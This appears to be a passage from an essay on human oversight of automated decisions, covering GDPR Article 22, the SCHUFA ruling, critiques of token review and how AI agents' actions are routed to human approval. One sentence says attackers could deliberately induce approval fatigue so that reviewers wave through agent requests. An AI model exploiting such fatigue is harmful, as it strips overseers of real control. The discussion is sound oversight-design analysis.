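The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

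The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA refused to disclose the weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the agency would claim that it decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

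The reservoir controller mostly falls outside this law because it works with rainfall, not personal data, but a bank's loan system falls within it. Suppose a bank uses the two triggers, and its model refuses an application for 3,000 euros by a wide margin. No person reviews the refusal, because the sum is small and the decision isn't close. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the refusal is lawful only under one of the exceptions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can demand that a person look at the case. It follows fairly directly from the text that the bank needs a third trigger, a request from the person affected, which works however confident the model is.

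The cases that do reach a loan officer are less clear. After SCHUFA, a bank can't assume that a person's involvement at the end makes the whole process human. But the Court didn't define what it means to draw "strongly" on a score, and the case concerned a score from another company, not a recommendation from the bank's own model. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who approves each recommendation in five seconds would probably fail that standard, and one who examines the file and sometimes disagrees would probably meet it. Courts often consult such guidelines but don't have to follow them.

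Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. So the loan applicant would have this right, but the flooded farmer would not.

### Blame without control

A law that requires human involvement in automated decisions can still achieve very little. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it add a person to supply an ability the algorithm lacks, but overlook problems that arise only when people and machines work together, such as automation bias.

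Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the worker at the end of the process. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

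For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, since police concluded that she had been streaming a television show. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes.

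This criticism is especially awkward for people who want review for the sake of responsibility. Even if the engineer doesn't have to improve the decision, her signature isn't enough, because she can answer for a release only if she knew what she was approving and could have refused. Otherwise the farmers learn who approved the release but get no more of an explanation than the controller could have printed.

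The reviewer's role should be defined before anyone is appointed to it. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. They advise regulators to decide what role the person should serve, and to regulate the person and algorithm together as one system, as they already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, providing justification, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. Different roles need different triggers for review, as the table shows for four of them at the reservoir.

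| Engineer's role | Cases to review | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the model | Those where a review is worth its cost | Facts that the model lacks |
| Give reasons to the people harmed | Every release that floods someone's land | Time to write the reasons, and contact with residents |
| Answer for the harm | Every release above the damage threshold | Power to refuse or change the release |
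| Slow things down | Every release that nobody can undo | A delay that the controller can't skip |

An operator who wants all four conditions met has to pay for them. When they fail, it would be unfair to hold a single engineer responsible for the cases she can't get to on the storm day, or for one that reached her ten minutes before the gates had to open. The responsibility belongs to whoever decided that one engineer was enough, and the operator should name that person in advance.

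Green would go further and shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both for democratic approval. For the reservoir, the water authority would have to test its engineers on past storms before relying on them, and residents would see the results. This fits the idea that someone must answer for the system as a whole.

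### Fitting oversight of agents to the risk

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on software agents that also favours selective review. Since people can't approve every step of a long task, the report recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and users should choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Monitoring, batch reviews and AI-assisted oversight would cover the rest.

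The companion report cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of four kinds of action: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything beyond limits the user has set. The first is close to the damage trigger. None corresponds to the gap trigger, so the list gives little support for having people settle near-ties. The report also cites a Microsoft proposal to escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions, which comes closer to the gap trigger.

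Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors also report that Anthropic and Perplexity warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. Attackers could cause this fatigue on purpose. The document is good evidence of what developers and governments currently recommend, but it doesn't test whether the recommended oversight works. It also describes methods for attributing responsibility when an agent fails as at an early stage.

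The companion report favours "graduated autonomy", in which people relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if the purpose of review is to catch errors. If the purpose is to have someone answer for the harm, a good record doesn't remove the need for review, because the farmers in case 3 have the same claim after a hundred correct releases as after one.

### An outcome to weigh or a requirement

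Consequentialists can value accountability too. Residents may trust a system more when a named person decides, engineers who expect to explain themselves may take more care, and written reasons help the operators learn. Let $V$ be the value of review from better decisions, $A$ the value of these other benefits and $c$ the cost of the review. A consequentialist reviews a case when

$$V + A > c$$

In case 3, $V$ is almost nothing and $c$ is 5, so the accountability has to be worth more than 5,000 euros. If the engineer wrongly refuses the release in one such storm out of a hundred, her mistakes add an average loss of 1% of 1,000, or 10, and $A$ has to exceed 15.

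People who hold the responsibility view don't put $A$ into the sum. They treat a human decision as a condition that certain acts must meet, much like a hard rule, except that it restricts how the system may decide and not what it may choose. If careful surveys found that residents trusted the controller just as much without an engineer, and that nobody became less careful, $A$ would be zero. The consequentialist would then stop reviewing case 3, but people who hold the responsibility view would continue.

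They also disagree about a review that is only for show. If an engineer merely clicked a button to approve the release but residents believed she had considered it, much of their trust would remain, and she would have less work to do. A consequentialist would object mainly because people might find out, while someone who thinks the farmers are owed a real decision would object even if no one ever found out.

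Supporters of the responsibility view can let the controller act alone when people would drown while it waited for an engineer, just as threshold deontologists allow exceptions to other rules when enough is at stake. But they reject dropping the review requirement to save review costs, however many small savings add up.

They still have to explain why the farmers need a human decision in each case. If it is enough that the water authority understood the controller, approved its thresholds in public and answers for the results, the operator could leave case 3 to the controller and still satisfy them. Someone who also wants the engineer to decide can reply that the authority approved a general rule without knowing whose land it would flood, whereas the engineer knows and can still refuse. That reply holds only if she has the time and power to refuse.
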